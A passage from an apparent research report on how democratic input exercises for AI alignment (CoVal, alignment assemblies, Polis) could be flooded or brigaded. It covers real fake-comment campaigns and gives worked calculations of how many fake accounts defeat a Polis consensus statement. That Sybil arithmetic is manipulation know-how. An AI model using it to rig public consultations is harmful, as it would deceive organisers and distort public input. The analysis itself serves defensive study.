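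The internal review compared the proposals with the company's safety policy, its planned changes, and risks that the survey could not measure, such as large-scale political persuasion. Reviewers were less likely to accept changes to the Model Spec's higher-priority rules.

### How CoVal counts a rating

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released a second dataset from the same survey (*CoVal*, 2026). It records the reasons behind people's rankings. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants saw six criteria that an answer might meet, such as presenting both sides. They rated each from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could write and rate criteria of their own. Nobody else saw these additions, so each had only one rater.

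The full dataset contains 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per prompt. If everyone who answered a prompt saw the same six criteria, roughly nine of the 15 came from individual participants and had only one rating each, so the rule for counting them matters a great deal.

When an answer satisfies a criterion, it receives the criterion's mean rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so 16 raters give a criterion only twice the weight of a single rater. The total for the answer is then divided by the highest total that any answer could achieve. Some invented examples show how this works:

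| Criterion | Raters | Mean rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and rated by one participant | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Shown to 16 participants | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| The same criterion after one more person rates it −10 | 17 | 5.06 | 10.3 |
| Three versions of one demand, each with its own author | 1 each | 10 | 30 in total |

One insincere participant can therefore get a demand counted at 10, almost as much as a criterion that 16 people rated 6. Simply adding up the ratings would have given the demand 10 and the criterion 96. The participant could also give the shared criterion the lowest possible rating, which would leave it at 10.3, against 10 for the demand.

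Splitting a demand into several criteria is even more effective. If three people all rated one shared criterion 10, it would contribute about 13, but if each wrote the same demand in different words, the three versions would contribute 30. The fourth root was meant to give popular criteria more weight without letting them dominate. It does nothing to limit organised groups when criteria are written in, because every new version starts with a single rater at full weight.

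A lone participant could distort what the crowd seemed to want on one question, but could hardly change which model looked best overall. If a prompt's other criteria could contribute at most 100 points, a planted criterion worth 10 would make up 9% of the new maximum. But each participant saw no more than 20 prompts, or 2% of those in the dataset, so planting one such criterion in every prompt they saw would move a model's average score by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

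Hitzig and colleagues used language models to clean the data before applying the rule. They removed entries such as "+1" and criteria that were contradictory, unclear or irrelevant to the prompt. This catches careless participants and perhaps some crude bots. A clearly worded criterion from someone with a hidden motive would pass, because the models were used to check the text, not its author.

CoVal-core, a shorter version of the dataset, deals better with duplicates. Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to merge criteria that expressed the same idea, and kept up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. In the full list for a question about universal basic income, four of the 13 criteria call for evidence or examples from places that have tried such policies. The core version combines them into one. If three people planted the same demand in different words, their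 criteria would be merged in the same way.

It is less clear how well CoVal-core guards against a single planted demand. Hitzig and colleagues selected the criteria with the highest average ratings, and on a plain average, a criterion that one person rated 10 ranks above one that sixteen people rated 6. They adjusted the scores when they merged criteria but do not explain how, so they may have raised the scores of popular ideas at that stage. They also report that CoVal-core often reflects participants' dominant views, which suggests that demands made by only one person were not usually selected.

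A planted criterion that survived as one of the four core criteria would determine a quarter of the score. In one synthetic prompt, a parent asked for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. A version of GPT-5 scored only 50% because its answer did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love and did not include both conversation starters and a short script. Both criteria are sensible, and nothing suggests that anyone planted them, but missing each one lowered the score by 25 percentage points.

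Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 prompts with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part in the original survey. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The result was similar for new and returning participants, so the criteria did not reflect only the tastes of the people who wrote them. The full and core versions ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, which suggests that the choice of counting rule made only a modest difference to these comparisons.

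The test did not include deliberately planted criteria. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a research tool and warn that people could game the scores if developers trained models to maximise them. They released the ratings partly so that others could try different ways of combining them. Recalculating the scores without any criterion that had only one rater would be a simple check.

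## How have alignment assemblies invited people, from open links to lotteries?

Anthropic's exercise and several of OpenAI's grant projects got their participants from survey companies. Alignment assemblies have recruited in more varied ways. Organisers have admitted anyone who followed a link, polled the people at a conference, matched samples to the population and, in Taiwan, sent text messages to random phone numbers.

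### Anyone who heard about it

Recursive Public, one of OpenAI's ten grant projects, was among the easiest to join. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran it with a research organisation called the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, the civic group behind the 2015 consultation on Uber. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) write in *Recursive Public* that they had no recruitment budget. They advertised through a website, social media, emails and newsletters, including one from Effective Altruism London, and relied on people to pass the invitation on. They found young people through a Chatham House youth network and Taiwanese participants through existing contacts.

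Nobody knows how many people saw these invitations, and it isn't clear how many accepted. Devine and colleagues list 528 people in an international cohort, 327 in a youth cohort and 212 in Taiwan, or 1,067 in total, but elsewhere they write that a little over 700 took part in the online consultations. The counts may differ because some people belonged to two cohorts or signed up without voting. Devine and colleagues do not describe any identity check or weighting.

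In the international cohort, 52% of participants lived in the UK, about 65% were men, and 52% worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues defend this mix with vTaiwan's principle of "voices in the room", which calls for including everyone with a stake in the question rather than mirroring the population. But the sample does not support their conclusion that a significant proportion of the general public wants to take part in governing AI, because responses to a newsletter's invitation don't show how many other people would have ignored it.

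The youth and Taiwanese cohorts both discussed whether an AI system's answers on matters such as women's rights should vary with local law and culture. Only 2 of 51 statements reached at least 70% agreement in the youth cohort, compared with 43 of 75 in the Taiwanese cohort. The cohorts voted on different statements, so the gap is not a clean measure of how far their opinions differed. Still, an organiser who had consulted only one cohort would have reported either deep division or broad consensus.

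The rules for counting consensus were also lenient for an open process. To map the international cohort's views, Devine and colleagues included any statement with more than five votes if over 75% of voters had given the same answer. Five matching votes out of six were enough, and one person with five accounts could have cast all five. The printed examples had between 46 and 87 votes for or against, so the low threshold probably affected minor points on the map more than the main findings.

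The team sent its results to OpenAI, which had funded the work but had not promised to act on them. Devine and colleagues note that this departed from vTaiwan's usual process, which leads to a decision by Taiwan's parliament.

### Members of a community

Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes free licences for sharing creative work, asked people at its October 2023 summit in Mexico City how it should respond when AI developers train on material under those licences. Creative Commons' *What does the CC Community Think about Regulating Generative AI?* reports that 25 people cast 604 votes on Polis, but also mentions 30 people present and voting. To interfere, an outsider would have had to attend the summit or get the link from an attendee.

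The small sample was a bigger problem than interference. Polis identified three opinion groups of four, nine and eight people (16%, 36% and 32% of participants). In the smallest group, which wanted Creative Commons to stick to what it already did well, one person changing their mind about a statement would have moved the group's support by 25 percentage points. Creative Commons acknowledged that the sample was too small to represent its community, which had more than 22,000 members on Slack alone. It did not survey attendees' demographics, but thought Americans and Europeans were probably overrepresented.

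In February and March 2024, the think tank Open Future ran a larger online assembly with Creative Commons and Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group. In *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons*, Hong and Tarkowski (2024) report that 265 people voted. The organisers were looking for activists, creators and people who look after public collections. They translated the material into Spanish and approached networks in several regions, but 182 of the 231 people who filled in a demographic form lived in Europe or North America.

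The demographic form was separate from the voting page, and some voters skipped it. Others voted on fewer than seven statements, so Polis did not assign them to an opinion group. Hong and Tarkowski had both an opinion group and demographic details for only 172 people. They could not match views to demographics for about a third of the voters, and they could not have weighted the full results.

This matters because AI experts voted differently from everyone else. Half of the self-described experts belonged to the group that was sceptical of regulation, compared with a fifth of the others. Experts made up 24% of participants, so sceptics should have been about 27% of the total, close to the 26% Polis reported. If half the participants had been experts, the sceptics' share would have risen to 35% without anyone changing their mind. A few more announcements on software developers' mailing lists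 might have been enough to attract that many experts. Hong and Tarkowski present the results as qualitative insights into the movement rather than a representative survey.

### Samples matched to the population

The Collective Intelligence Project's first assembly with OpenAI, in June 2023, aimed to represent the whole American public. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the project's report, says the organisers recruited 1,000 people who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. It does not name a recruitment company or describe an identity check. The match was looser than the report suggests. Only 4.1% of participants were 75 or older, about half that group's share of American adults. The organisers did not match participants on race or education.

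The question was what people most wanted to ensure as AI is made safe for the public. Participants answered it on All Our Ideas, a website that shows two statements at a time, asks which is better, and ranks the statements by how often they win. Promoting a particular statement this way is slower than on a site where people can go straight to it. If the site picked pairs at random from the 136 statements, each statement would have appeared in one pair out of 68. A person would soon tire of clicking through the other pairs, though software could keep going.

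CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five. The moderators removed nonsense such as "Kkk", but they also removed a statement that may well have been sincere, that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", because nobody could act on it. CIP concluded that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West", but the ranking could not show how many participants would have preferred to stop AI development altogether.

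OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, but did not say how many, and CIP does not explain whether their votes went into the same ranking. If they did, the results mixed a matched sample with an unknown number of people who already used the product.

Six of the thousand participants then met OpenAI's staff at a roundtable. CIP chose them by contacting the first few people who had volunteered and talking to each for 15 to 30 minutes to make sure they were serious. This favored quick and eager volunteers, so the careful matching used for the full group did not extend to the roundtable, where participants could have the most influence. The six participants' comments helped CIP define "overreliance" on AI, one of its main findings.

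OpenAI attended the roundtable and responded to the report, as it had agreed to do as a "committed audience". In its two-paragraph response, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed related work, but it did not accept or reject CIP's six recommendations one by one.

CIP's later project, Global Dialogues, applies the matched-sample approach worldwide. Prolific supplies the participants, and discussions take place on Remesh, the platform Konya and colleagues had used. CIP's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) described the process as monthly, but by August 2025 rounds took place every eight weeks, according to remarks by CIP's director at an OpenAI event, published as *Democratizing AI* (2025). Each round has about 1,000 participants from some 70 countries.

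*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study for Prolific, describes how Prolific recruits the project's participants. Prolific gives each region a quota in proportion to its population, so if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of participants should come from there. It also balances participants by sex and country in regions where it has plenty of members, but where it has few, anyone in the region can take part on a first-come, first-served basis. Such a region's quota could then be filled mostly by people from one well-connected country. If a quota fills slowly, staff advertise the study again or message members directly. Banks credits Prolific with "rigorous verification" but does not explain what it verifies.

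Global Dialogues found that about half of its participants used AI every day by choice, which suggests that they are unusual. Around a quarter of the world's population is offline, so if the sample were representative, about two thirds of everyone with internet access would have been using AI daily in 2025, which is hard to believe. People who answer online studies for pay probably use AI much more than their neighbours do, and regional quotas cannot correct for this. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) nevertheless calls Global Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI.

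CIP also writes that six rounds in 2025 involved over 10,000 participants, but six rounds of 1,000 make 6,000. The larger figure may include pilots or other projects. CIP does not say whether someone could join several rounds, which would make the number of different people even smaller.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings, but it does not identify any decision they changed as a result. The project's web page, *Global Dialogues*, invites organisations to become committed audiences, as OpenAI did in 2023, but names none that have done so for this project. For 2026, CIP planned to expand in the Global South, publish an annual index of public trust in AI, and follow the same participants over time. Following the same participants would give it a new reason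 to check identities, since a panel account that changes hands between rounds would look like a person who has changed their mind.

### A text message from the government

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs became a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) in May 2023. Their first assembly used vTaiwan's methods to discuss generative AI, in connection with a government event called the Ideathon. CIP wrote in *Alignment Assemblies*, a list of its pilots, that the results would directly structure the Ideathon and enter government policy over the following year. Neither that list nor the ministry's overview page, also titled *Alignment Assemblies*, gives the number of participants or explains how the organisers invited them.

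The ministry documented its next assembly much better. On 23 March 2024, several hundred people met online for an afternoon to discuss how large internet platforms should use AI against false information, and how far the government should regulate them. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the event with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They recruited most participants by civic lottery.

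The organisers sent the invitations as 200,000 text messages. They generated the mobile numbers at random, according to *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024). They sent the messages from 111, a number the government reserves for official texts, so that people would know they were not a scam. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, later said that about 170,000 of the messages arrived.

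Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports 1,760 valid replies in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, about one for every hundred messages delivered. From these, the organisers drew a group that matched the population on gender, age and place of residence. Of the 447 people who attended, 436 stayed throughout and completed surveys before and after the discussion. The organisers then weighted the answers by gender, age and region.

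With so few replies, the draw could only balance a pool of people who were already willing to spend an afternoon talking about AI. The organisers wanted about half of the group to need a computer or the internet at work, because a government study had found that 53.6% of employees did, but 92.7% of the participants did. Only 11.7% had no education beyond high school. Weighting by gender, age and region could do little to correct either imbalance. The ministry's figures don't support Tang's later description of the group as mirroring the population in education and occupation too.

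The organisers also planned to recruit about 50 people from the digital industry outside the lottery, by sending the same questionnaire link to digital and news media companies or sharing it on social networks. These recruits were to discuss the issues in separate groups. The final count included 104 digital workers, but the ministry does not say how many of them came through the lottery, which alone had drawn 573 replies from digital workers. The organisers had good reason to want professional knowledge in the discussion, but open recruitment also let people with a professional interest in how platforms are regulated join without being invited through the lottery.

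The ministry does not describe an identity check. A text message reaches a phone rather than a particular person, and the recipient could have forwarded the link. But the format gave some protection, because participants talked in groups of about ten, and someone with several accounts would have had to keep up several conversations at once. Of the assemblies that ran on Polis or All Our Ideas, only the one at the Creative Commons summit had comparable protection.

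The discussion changed some results more than most sampling errors would. The share of participants who thought platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data fell from 83% before the discussion to 56% afterwards.

Taiwan's assembly was the closest of these to a body with the power to act, because the ministry had commissioned it. In April 2024, the ministry discussed the results with large technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models for government evaluation. The ministry also links the assembly to a draft anti-fraud law that would require advertisers to disclose deepfakes, but says only that the law is in line with public expectations. It treats participants' opinions as a reference for officials rather than something officials had promised to answer.

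At the OpenAI event in 2025, Tang described Global Dialogues as an attempt to extend what had worked for about 450 people in Taiwan to 5,000 people around the world. Online discussion may well scale up, but CIP did not extend the random invitations, because it has no equivalent of the 111 number across 70 countries and recruits from a paid panel instead.

The table compares the assemblies. "Not stated" means that the organisers' accounts discussed above do not give the information.

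| Assembly | Frame or source of participants | Invited | Took part | Identity check | Weighting | Who promised to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Public, 2023 | No frame; open outreach and existing networks | Not stated | Over 700, or 1,067 across cohorts | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody; results went to OpenAI |
| Creative Commons summit, 2023 | People at the summit | Not stated | 25 (also given as 30) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
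| Open Future follow-up, 2024 | No frame; open outreach | Not stated | 265 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CIP with OpenAI, 2023 | Not stated; quotas by age, gender, income and region | Not stated | 1,000, plus some ChatGPT users | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Taiwan, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The ministry, according to CIP |
| Taiwan, 2024 | Random mobile numbers, plus digital industry contacts | 200,000 texts | 447 | Not stated | Gender, age and region | Not stated; the ministry commissioned it |
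| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Prolific's opt-in panel, with regional quotas | Not stated | About 1,000 a round | "Rigorous verification", not explained | Not stated | Not stated |

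## Have public consultations been flooded or brigaded in practice?

Few organisers of alignment assemblies described how they checked identities. This omission matters more because people have tried to manipulate consultations outside AI on a very large scale.

### Comments under other people's names

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, invited comments on a plan to repeal its "net neutrality" rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites, or charging companies more for faster service. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake, according to an investigation by the New York Attorney General's office (Arbel, 2021, Associated Press).

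Two operations produced about nine tenths of the fake comments the FCC received on net neutrality in 2017. NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on outside companies to make repeal appear to have grassroots support. Investigators traced 8.5 million comments to this campaign. According to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*, another 7.7 million apparently came from a 19-year-old college student and the rest from unknown sources. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) adds that there were fakes on both sides.

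The student's comments were a simple Sybil attack, with one person posing as millions. The industry's campaign was more elaborate. Its contractors included lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) describes how they attracted people with prizes. In WBFO's *AG report millions of fake comments submitted during net neutrality repeal* (2021), Attorney General Letitia James accuses marketing companies of "co-opting their identities and fabricating responses", so someone who wanted a free gift could be recorded as opposing net neutrality. CircleID adds that half a million fake letters also went to Congress.

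Because the names belonged to real people, the FCC would not have caught these comments by checking that each name and address existed. It would have had to ask those people whether they had written them. Asking the sponsors would not have helped much either. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, although the companies had ignored warning signs. Three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million.

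Signs of fraud were visible in 2017, but the Attorney General did not publish the full findings until May 2021, long after the repeal. The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that federal agencies must consider comments rather than count them as votes, and the FCC's chairman already favoured repeal. But the fakes made the comment total useless as a measure of public opinion.

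Broadband for America paid only about 50 cents for each fake comment. At that price, the pharmacy owner's 201 votes would have cost about $100.

### Letters from an AI-powered platform

A more recent case involves software that its makers advertise as AI. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, a number its spokesperson called unusually high, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

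The Los Angeles Times, in an investigation reprinted by Government Technology, used public records requests to trace the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Staff at the regulator confirmed this. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company.

The regulator's staff had also contacted a small sample of the people whose names were on the comments. At least three said they had not written to the agency or did not know about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). The campaigners who gave this account supported the rules, and they acknowledged that the extent of the campaign, its funding and the number of misused identities remained unknown. CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas infrastructure in North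 Carolina, where local officials reported denials from constituents. California lawmakers also asked for an investigation in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

Three denials show that something went wrong, but not that all 20,000 comments were fake. Planning Magazine wrote more cautiously in June 2026 that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. It is easy to confuse whether software wrote a comment with whether the person named on it agreed to send it. A letter sent in the name of someone who never saw it is fake, even if a human wrote every word. But a resident who opposes the rules, asks a chatbot to put this into words and sends the result has taken part sincerely, much like someone who signs a form letter.

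The 2017 campaigns happened before today's language models existed, so AI did not create the problem. But AI makes it easy to word every letter differently, and consultation organisers cannot find such fakes by searching for repeated text.

Organisers can still detect false comments by contacting the supposed authors. If 5% of comments are false, an organiser who reaches 60 randomly chosen authors has a 95% chance of finding at least one who did not write the comment attributed to them. If only 1% are false, the organiser needs to reach about 300 for the same chance. These figures hold only if people answer honestly and the attacker does not control the contact details. Contacting this many people takes much less work than reading 20,000 comments, but the organiser, or a survey company acting for it, must know how to reach the participants.

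Nobody has shown that the letters changed the board's decision, but they could have reversed it by persuading only two members.

### Two Polis conversations out of 271

Unlike comments to a regulator, votes on Polis often have no names attached. The largest collection of Polis data comes from *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of how the software, organisers and participants shape results. Gelauff searched the web for mentions of Polis conversations and obtained usable data for 271, with 8.6 million votes in total.

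Gelauff then reduced these conversations to 119 for the main analysis. Of those excluded, 94 had fewer than 100 voters and 50 had no clearly defined voting period. Gelauff quarantined another six and removed two because of "vote-integrity concerns".

Two exclusions out of 271 do not establish that fewer than 1% of Polis conversations are attacked. Gelauff does not explain what raised the concerns or how the checks worked, and a concern may not reflect a real attack. If the checks caught one attack in ten and never raised a false alarm, two exclusions would suggest about 20 attacks. If both exclusions were false alarms, they would not be evidence of any attacks.

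Attacks are also hard to detect in the data. Polis usually recognises a participant by a cookie, a small file in the browser, so someone who clears their cookies can return as a new participant. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants returned for a second. An attacker who repeated a session like that with 50 different cookies would look like 50 typical participants.

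A sudden rush of votes is not proof of cheating either. The biggest conversation in the collection, with more than 33,000 participants, came from Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement that asked its early supporters in 2018 what it should stand for. About a quarter of the responses arrived in the first 24 hours. That might look like brigading in a public consultation, but these supporters were the people the organisers wanted to hear from.

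The collection contains only Polis conversations whose organisers made their data available and whose web addresses Gelauff could find, so it is not a random sample. An organiser who noticed that someone had hijacked a conversation might prefer not to publish it. Even a perfect count of attacks among the 271 would therefore not give the rate for all Polis conversations, let alone for those about AI.

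### Did Uber mobilise its drivers and riders?

Few Polis conversations were more worth manipulating than vTaiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber. Uber and the taxi companies both had money at stake, and the government had promised to respond to the results. *vTaiwan* (Barry, 2016) describes a process in which the government agrees to act on points of consensus or explain one by one why it cannot yet do so.

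The organisers wanted interested groups to bring their members, so they spread Polis links through Facebook advertisements and the networks of people with a stake in the issue. Tang, who helped run the consultation, recalls a message announcing the online discussion to taxi companies, unions and Uber drivers, and has described the strategy as an attempt to engage "all the drivers in Taiwan". The organisers sent the link to the different groups within the same hour because, Tang explains, early visitors would otherwise have seen only Uber drivers and lost interest. They were evidently less worried about groups mobilising than about one side mobilising first.

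The published data contain hints of organised activity by Uber's opponents. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng studied daily records of the poll, in which 1,737 participants cast 47,539 votes. The published timestamps show that four statements critical of Uber arrived within 18 seconds on 15 July. The next day, 11 statements arrived in 49 minutes, and seven of them called for Uber to be shut down or blamed the government for tolerating it. Somebody may have pasted in a prepared list, or a taxi company may have forwarded the link. But moderators were also adding statements and rewording long ones, so some of these may be theirs.

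If this was a campaign, it was not very successful. One of the 11 statements called on the government to suspend Uber's business and said that citizens did not need to give their opinions. It received more negative votes than any other statement in the exercise.

The balance of participants also changed. The group opposed to Uber was larger on the third day, but by 14 August the group in favour appeared to be larger. Uber may have urged its drivers and riders to vote in the meantime, taxi drivers may have responded to the invitation faster than passengers, or Polis may have moved people between groups as they voted on more statements. Moats and Tseng do not report any campaign by Uber. Uber's own analysis of the results, in vTaiwan's *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*, does not mention asking anyone to vote either, but Uber would have had little reason to disclose this, so the omission is only weak evidence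 that it did not. It is plausible that Uber mobilised its supporters, but these records do not establish it.

If Uber did send the link to every driver and frequent rider, that seems legitimate, because the organisers had asked the companies to do this and the recipients were real people affected by the decision. It would have become brigading if Uber had told them how to vote on particular statements to secure the result it wanted, and it would have been worse still if Uber had concealed its role or recruited people with no stake in Taiwanese transport. An organiser would need to see the messages to know which of these happened, because a driver who votes for Uber out of conviction leaves the same voting record as one who follows instructions.

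A Danish case that Moats and Tseng recount from earlier research shows why filtering out organised groups can be a mistake. A municipality was consulting people on the future of its schools, partly through Facebook, and unionised teachers "bombed" the page with messages questioning the consultation's authority. Researchers then mapped the discussion by which hashtags appeared together, which made the teachers' protest look like one concern among many. This greatly reduced the effect of a coordinated campaign, but it also obscured the objections of the people who worked in the schools.

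vTaiwan's organisers believed that their software made mobilisation pointless. The poll's introduction, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, told participants that it was not a headcount and that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point. Tang later made the same argument with a thousand people who all vote identically and end up as "a dot" on the map of opinions.

This is true of the map but not of the percentages beside it. For example, Uber's analysis reported that 82% of 487 participants thought a service similar to carpooling, in which the driver charges the passengers, was workable. If 200 of those participants had been riders whom Uber had told to agree, support among the other 287 would have been 69%, still a clear majority but a less impressive figure for Uber to publish. Uber's representatives also cited the poll when they met officials and taxi companies that August,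 according to archive.tw's transcript, *UberX consultation* (2015).

Neither side got everything it wanted. In May 2016, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus, which allowed high-end taxis booked through an app as long as they did not undercut existing fares. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that relations with Uber remained tense and that fines for its drivers had recently increased.

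### No recorded attack on an AI experiment

There appears to be no record of a fake-account attack or brigading campaign against a democratic input experiment for AI. The closest case is Anthropic's 2023 exercise, from which probably 92 participants were removed as "invalid" without explanation, and nothing suggests that they were working together.

Low stakes are one likely reason. Broadband companies stood to gain from the repeal of net neutrality, and gas companies from the defeat of the appliance rules. But nobody had promised to adopt the results of most AI experiments, and OpenAI's staff could still reject any change to the Model Spec. A company that wanted ChatGPT to recommend its products would probably have gained more by spending its money elsewhere.

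Closed recruitment also helps to explain the lack of brigading in the panel-based exercises. It explains the lack of fakes less well, because panels also get duplicate and automated respondents. It does not apply to open exercises such as Recursive Public or Open Future's assembly on AI and the commons. At the price the broadband industry paid for its comments, an attacker could have matched the 265 voters in Open Future's assembly for about $130. The low cost suggests that few people cared enough to try, or that an attempt went unnoticed.

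The AI experiments may have been attacked without anyone noticing, because a small, competent attack would not have shown up in the published record. A state prosecutor needed several years to establish what had happened at the FCC. In California, establishing the facts required journalists to file public records requests and staff to contact the supposed authors. None of the AI experiments has reported a similar investigation, and several did not collect the information needed for one.

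The open exercises probably avoided brigading mainly because little was at stake, and the panel-based ones because recruitment was closed. But neither explanation can be tested until organisers look for attacks, and there have been too few experiments for a clean record to be very reassuring. Even if auditors had thoroughly checked 20 experiments and found no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level.

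## How few accounts could change a Polis result?

A small number of accounts can change a Polis result. In the main example below, 24 extra accounts defeat a statement that 88% of 1,000 participants support. Four accounts can be enough when few people have voted on a statement.

### How Polis tells participants apart

By default, people can vote on Polis without logging in. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Identity*, the website asks them to sign in through Facebook or Twitter only when they want to add a statement. Polis uses cookies to recognise anonymous voters, so someone who votes on a phone and then on a laptop counts as two participants. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that an anonymous user can also vote "an unlimited amount of times" by opening new private browser windows.

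Organisers can require a social media login for voting too. This slows an attacker down because Twitter allowed only one account per email address, but most people can get another address in a few minutes.

Organisers who already know whom they want to invite can do better by sending each person a single-use link, which keeps outsiders out without revealing who cast which votes. They can also embed the conversation in their own website and supply an identifier for each participant. The Computational Democracy Project's *xid* describes a typical use of the second method, in which a polling company has a table of people's demographic details. The organiser emails each person a link containing a code, and a script on the web page passes the code to Polis. The code appears beside that person's votes in the exported data, so the organiser can match votes to age or region and look for duplicates,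 but participants are no longer anonymous to the organiser.

Personal links do not remove duplicates automatically. The Computational Democracy Project's *Configuration Scenarios* warns organisers who use these identifiers that they must merge all records from the same link. Otherwise, they may count one invited person several times. Personal links also don't help organisers who want anyone to be able to join, since they have no list of people to send links to.

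### From votes to opinion groups

Polis stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Small and colleagues explain that an "agree" counts as 1, a "disagree" as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people have not voted on most statements, so the software fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote. Gelauff found that the minimum of seven votes does not apply to people who have voted on every available statement.

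The software then reduces this table to a flat map. It finds the two directions along which voting patterns differ most and gives every participant a position on each, so people who vote alike end up close together. This step discards a lot of information. In the 2015 consultation on Uber, the first direction captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second about 6%.

Finally, the software tries dividing the points on the map into two, three, four and five clusters, and uses the tightest and best separated set as the opinion groups. There are therefore always at least two groups, even when nearly everybody agrees. Gelauff had the reported number of groups for 114 conversations, and about three quarters of those had two.

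An attacker therefore has to cast at least seven votes from each account, which takes about a minute at the pace of a typical participant. The attacker can also choose which group the accounts join by voting as its members do. This is easiest when the organiser has switched on the full visualisation, which lets participants click on a group and see which statements distinguish it from the others.

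### Why a majority is not enough

Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' agreement rates:

score = *P*(agree in group 1) × *P*(agree in group 2) × … for every group

*P* is the number of "agree" votes in the group divided by all the group's votes on the statement, including passes. A pass therefore lowers *P* as much as a disagreement does. Polis adds 1 to the top of the fraction and 2 to the bottom, so a statement with no votes starts at one half.

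Suppose group A has 600 members, who all support a statement, and group B has 400, of whom 20% support it. Overall support is 68%, but the score is only 1 × 0.20 = 0.20. More supporters in group A would not raise the score, because its agreement rate is already 100%. The pharmacy owner's 201 accounts, which reversed a simple majority vote, would therefore not change the score if they all joined group A.

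The same multiplication gives each group something close to a veto. Anthropic's cut-off in 2023 happened to fall at 0.723, so a statement failed if agreement in any group was below 72.3%, even if everyone else supported it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this is deliberate: a single small group united against a statement should be able to keep its score low, to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". Unfortunately, someone who can imitate such a group can block statements just as easily.

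Small groups are the best place to put fake accounts, because the formula does not weight groups by size. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Structure of Bridging* with 60 supporters spread over groups of 70 and 30 people. If 60% of each group supports the statement, the score is 0.36. If 30 of the 60 supporters are in each group, the score rises to 0.43.

### Twenty-four opponents or ninety-five supporters

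Suppose again that group A has 600 members and group B has 400. This time, 90% of group A and 85% of group B support a statement, so it scores 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and passes a fixed cut-off of 0.723. For the statement to keep passing, group B's agreement rate must stay at or above *t* = 0.723 ÷ 0.90 = 0.803.

An attacker adds accounts that vote like group B on everything else but disagree with this statement. If group B has *n* members and an agreement rate of *p*, the number of accounts needed is

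*n*(*p* − *t*)/*t* = 400 × (0.85 − 0.803)/0.803 ≈ 23.2,

or 24 in whole accounts. Group B then has 340 supporters out of 424, or 80.2%, and the statement fails. Overall support has fallen only from 88% to 86%.

Lifting a statement takes more work. If group B starts equally far below *t*, at about 75.7%, the attacker needs

*n*(*t* − *p*)/(1 − *t*) ≈ 95

added supporters. One more opponent makes a big difference to a group that mostly agrees, while one more supporter hardly changes it. At this cut-off, it costs about four times as much to lift a statement as to sink one from the same distance. If group B needed only 50% agreement, the costs would be equal, so a demanding threshold makes it harder to push a statement through and easier to block one.

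These calculations assume that the groups do not change, everybody votes on the statement, and the software does not adjust the fractions. The last assumption makes little difference, because the usual adjustment lowers the number of opponents needed from 24 to 22.

The assumption that everyone votes matters much more. In the conversations that Gelauff classed as open-ended, where participants keep adding statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of the available statements. If only 60 of group B's 400 members had voted on the statement, four opponents would be enough to defeat it. The table shows the results for other levels of support, with group A's support fixed at 90%.

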